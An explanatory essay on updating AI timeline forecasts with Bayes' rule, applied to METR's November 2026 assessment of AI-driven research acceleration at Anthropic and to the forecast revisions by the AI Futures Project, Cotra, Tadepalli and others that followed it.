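A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. When the ratio is four, seeing the evidence multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by four. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of one and should not change the odds, however striking it is.

Suppose that early in 2027 the newest models' time horizons imply a doubling time of three months (all the numbers in her example are invented). Her fast case needs a doubling time of about two and a half months, while the threshold route in her central pool assumes five. She judges that a doubling time this short had a 40% chance of appearing in the fast case, 10% in the pool, where it would mostly be noise, and 2.5% in the slow case. She divides each chance by the pool's 10%, multiplies the case's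 weight by the result, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Case | Old weight | Likelihood ratio | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15% | 4 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Pool | 70% | 1 | 0.70 | 52% |
| Slow | 15% | 1/4 | 0.04 | 3% |

The ratios are guesses, so she repeats the calculation with weaker ones.

| | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 43 months | 18 months to 13 years | 20% |
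| Ratios of 4 and 1/4 | 29 months | 13 months to 6.8 years | 40% |
| Ratios of 2 and 1/2 | 36 months | 15 months to 8.8 years | 29% |

She ignores the few weeks that have passed since she published. She also changes only the weights of the cases. A three-month doubling time is a reason to shorten the doubling time inside the pool as well, so 29 months is probably a little late.

If another group now reports the same doubling time from the same models and tasks, she can't multiply her odds by four again. Given what she already knows, the second group was almost certain to get the same result whichever case is true, so the likelihood ratio of its report is close to one.

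### Predictable changes of mind

Before the doubling time came in, her weights implied a 13% chance of a figure that short. Seeing it raises her chance of arrival within two years from 20% to 40%. Not seeing it would have lowered that chance to 17%, by the same arithmetic. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, the average is

0.13 × 40% + 0.87 × 17% = 20%,

which is where she started. This is true of anyone who follows Bayes' rule: the probability she expects to hold in future equals the one she holds now. If she expected to be at 30% next month, she would already have a reason to be at 30% today.

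Evidence can count in favour of a hypothesis only if its absence would have counted against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned this way in April 2026 about researchers at AI companies who expected automated coding soon. If nobody at the companies had thought the Automated Coder (AC) possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that it was, so some researchers thinking it possible is weak evidence that it is.

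A forecaster whose revisions keep going in the same direction has probably been making each one too small. Suppose the evidence justifies raising her estimate from 20% to 40%, but she raises it to 25%, then 30%, then 35%. Anyone watching could predict her next revision, so she could have predicted it too. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, four in a row would go in the same direction one time in eight.

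A forecaster can revise her date in the same direction many times without making a mistake, because small moves one way can balance a rare large move the other way. If her forecast depends on a breakthrough that has a 2% chance of happening in any month, she should make the date slightly later each month it doesn't happen and much earlier when it does.

A forecaster can also change her estimate too much. If she gives an event probability *p*, the sum of her squared changes from then until the question is settled should average *p*(1 − *p*). For an event at 20%, that is 0.16. One jump from 20% to 55% adds 0.12. Someone who jumps to 55%, returns to 20% and jumps to 55% again has a total of 0.37, more than twice the average, and is probably reacting to noise.

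### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Several well-known forecasters applied these rules in public when they changed their dates within days of reading METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

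METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rest of its conclusions depend to varying degrees on judgement.

| Finding | METR's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measured |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured, but the choice is a judgement |
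| The same, including all developers' models | 1.4 times | Measured |
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Judged |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Judged |
| Faster growth in training compute as a cause | METR is confident it wasn't one | Judged from internal data |

The 95% interval covers only the noise in the index. The choice of analysis matters about as much, since 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration and 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR offers two explanations for the figure falling to 1.4 when it includes other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its series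 is probably the better guide.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the jump in scores at Claude Mythos Preview, raises two other doubts. Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index. Mythos Preview may also belong to a new and larger class of model, and if it used more compute than the trend implied, later models might return to a slower pace. METR's confidence about training compute partly answers the second doubt, as do the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks a single step up at Mythos could explain the scores of the public models alone, but not those of the unreleased models as well. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

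The 80% figure has much weaker support than the 1.9 figure. METR calls it a guess with substantial uncertainty, and thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". All the measurements come from tasks with clear answers, on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have started to saturate.

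### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

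An outside forecaster therefore has to update on METR's opinion. The right likelihood ratio depends on how often a group like METR would arrive at "about twice" if the true figure were, say, 1.3. One worry is that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions, as it acknowledges. Another is that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, although a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration, and people who find the opposite of what they expected deserve somewhat more trust.

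Anthropic's statements are a partial check. In August the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would have guessed a much lower number from it.

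In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

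### The AI Futures Project's response

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's report. METR's two main judgements were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took these to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. In their August models, such a speedup had less than a 4% chance.

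They responded by filtering the simulation's runs, each of which is one possible future with its own settings. They discarded the runs in which the speedup in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate and looked at the dates in the rest. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, with a likelihood of one for runs that match and zero for those that don't.

The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in the remaining runs was February 2027, only three months away. Lifland and colleagues also compared this with several simpler methods.

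| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching a speedup of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

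The filtered model is the fastest partly because the matching runs tend to start with better research taste. In the median matching run, AI in September 2026 is already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments. The model also lets automation keep speeding up research, which the research-taste line leaves out. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the model's dates later, because the remaining runs had slower growth than those that matched November alone.

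The February 2027 result deserves less weight than the simpler results, and Lifland and colleagues seem to have given it less, since they settled on SAR at some point in 2027. Filtering on 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not be surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3. The surviving runs are also of a kind the model rarely produces, so nobody had much reason to check them before. If the model gave a low chance to what happened because one of its equations is wrong, every surviving run still uses that equation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

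How far a forecaster updates depends heavily on how she treats uncertainty. Suppose she really had given a 1.7-fold speedup a 4% chance, and thinks METR's report was six times as likely if the speedup was real (an invented ratio). Her odds go from 1 in 24 to 6 in 24, which makes the speedup only 20% likely. To consider it more likely than not, she would need a ratio above 24, which is hard to justify for a guess based on redacted evidence. Anyone who believed METR's figure straight away had either given it more than 4% all along or decided that the 4% had been a mistake. Deciding it was a mistake is a good reason to update, since the 4% came from a model that its own authors never fully trusted.

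The simpler methods are useful because they don't depend on that part of the model. But most of them still use Anthropic's data from the same few months, so their agreement can't rule out a fault in the data.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because progress depends on more than researchers' labour.

An AI's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute wasn't growing any faster, so all the extra progress must come from software. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If it accounted for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

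Better software in turn comes from researchers' labour and from the compute for their experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, which makes

software speed = √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine, which is the square of two to three.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and fast progress uses them up faster. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the labour speedup at about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. She notes that this fits well with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported 12 times.

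If Cotra is right, each better model speeds up the researchers who build the next one, and a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Because she squares the starting figure, her answer is very sensitive to it. If she started from 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, instead of 2, software would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour about three times. That is still a large speedup, but it is well within the range of other estimates. The agreement with the staff polls adds little support, because the polls could easily be too high.

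### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind within about two weeks. His main objection is about experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Cotra assumed it had stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers have become much more productive has good reason to give them more of it, and he thinks it would be crazy for Anthropic not to.

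In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI gave no extra help. In Cotra's formula, it would also halve the labour speedup, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times. In a follow-up on 28 November, Tadepalli calculated that allowing for extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The table shows how this changes the figure that the AI Futures Project used to filter its model. Each entry is the speedup due to AI, calculated as the overall pace raised to the power of AI's share.

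| Overall pace | 80% due to AI | 50% due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so with a pace of 1.4, AI's contribution would not surprise him at all. The size of the update therefore depends heavily on the share credited to AI, which METR guessed, and on whether to include other developers.

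Tadepalli is persuasive about the arithmetic, but the word "due" is ambiguous. If Anthropic gave researchers more compute *because* AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the cause can continue. Anthropic can move only a limited amount of compute from other uses to experiments, whereas better models could keep speeding up labour. If experimental compute explains half the acceleration, extrapolating all of it is a mistake. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to settle this. METR had planned to check how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped a little, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

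He also disputes the step from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the AI Futures Project's model treats as one more result of faster AI research. Many people with long timelines expect a barrier at that step, such as slow data collection in other fields. METR's report was equally likely whether or not such a barrier exists, so its likelihood ratio on that dispute is one.

Those people should still revise their TED-AI forecasts. Suppose someone gave SAR a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it did, gave TED-AI a 30% chance of following by the end of that year (invented numbers). Her chance of TED-AI by then was 6%. If METR's report raises her chance of SAR to 55% and leaves the 30% unchanged, her chance of TED-AI rises to 16.5%. That is nearly triple her earlier forecast but still far below the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave. Their range requires TED-AI to follow SAR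 quickly. Even if SAR were certain to arrive in 2027, TED-AI would need at least a 35% chance of following in the same year.

Some evidence from other companies points to slower progress. Tadepalli calculates that faster labour produces an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times, based on the trade-offs OpenAI's researchers said they would accept, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models have also caught up on public benchmarks, although the company's figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI help with research decided which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He concedes that the gap between the companies' internal models may still exist.

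Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". When METR published, some people wrote that they felt physically ill. A forecaster can test herself for this asymmetry by asking what she would have done if METR had found a pace of 1.2. If she would have kept her dates, she was letting the report move them in only one direction. That is legitimate only if she had thought a high figure very unlikely, so that many small updates in the other direction could balance one large one.

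### Overreaction and late reaction

Mowshowitz updated only slightly after METR's report, because he had already made his major updates. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. He was surprised that METR and so many others were surprised, and he asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. He thinks many of the November updates corrected an earlier failure to update.

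He is saying that the report's likelihood ratio was close to 1 for anyone who had taken in the earlier figures, since someone who already believed 1.7 learned little from 1.9. This is fair to people who had seen those figures and ignored them. But a company that sells AI and is raising money has reasons to describe its progress as fast, so a cautious reader could have discounted its statements and then updated a lot when an outside group with access to the data reached a similar number. That reader wasn't late to update, but probably discounted the company's statements too heavily if METR's result came as a shock.

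He also worries that some people have overreacted and now expect superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at not far under 50%, and he would be surprised to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. So he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the date less than his complaint about overreaction might suggest. He notes that small differences in acceleration become large differences in dates, so a plan that only works if SAR arrives by the end of 2027 is as bad as one that assumes it will arrive later.

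Others changed their forecasts at about the same time. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone who has already updated on METR's report shouldn't count forecasts like this as further confirmation, because they largely reflect the same evidence.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier for the third time in 2026. The table gives the medians for AC up to August. In November the project focused on SAR, which is harder to achieve, so the last row understates the move.

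| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of slow updating, since this would happen one time in four if each move were equally likely to go either way. The longer record also includes a large move in the other direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the group's current model, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in the subtitle of their April post that they had said they would update in both directions.

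The group also gave reasons for each revision. In April these included new time-horizon results and the sudden popularity of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. In August the main change was a new method based on coding uplift. It would be unreasonable to hold these revisions against the group, since anyone who publishes their reasons every few months will show more changes than someone who forecasts only once.

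A rough check suggests that the November move was not too large for the August forecasts. Lifland's August percentiles for AC imply about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, if the dates between his 10th percentile and his median follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. His chance of SAR by then must have been lower. By November he thought SAR in 2027 more likely than not, so his odds had risen at least fourfold in three months. But an outcome with a 20% chance isn't very surprising, and his August interval, which ran to 2070, had left room for it. Kokotajlo had less far to move, because he had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

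The model did much worse on the speedup than the group did on the dates. It gave METR's figure less than a 4% chance at best, in a post that described the group as "somewhat more confident" than before. The December model also gave later dates than its predecessor, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that change was a mistake, and part of the movement during 2026 was a return to the group's earlier view. In that case, the swings look like overconfidence about one input, followed by a prompt response to the evidence. If METR is wrong and the true speedup is 1.3, the August model was closer to the truth and the November move was an overreaction.

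Greenblatt handled the same input more safely by saying in advance what would change his mind. In the title of his Redwood Research post, he committed to radically shortening his timelines if Anthropic's employees really had become four times as productive. He defined this as AI helping them as much as being able to work four hours for every hour that passed, without AI and without tiring. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time. Because he set the threshold beforehand, readers can check whether he updates when the evidence reaches it, and he has less room to dismiss the evidence afterwards.

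The November forecasts will soon be tested too, because 2027 ends in 13 months. If SAR doesn't arrive, the forecasters should lower their probability of SAR in 2027 a little in most months, and these steady cuts wouldn't mean they were updating too slowly. Moving the forecast back to 2030 in the spring and then to an earlier date again in the summer would be much harder to defend.
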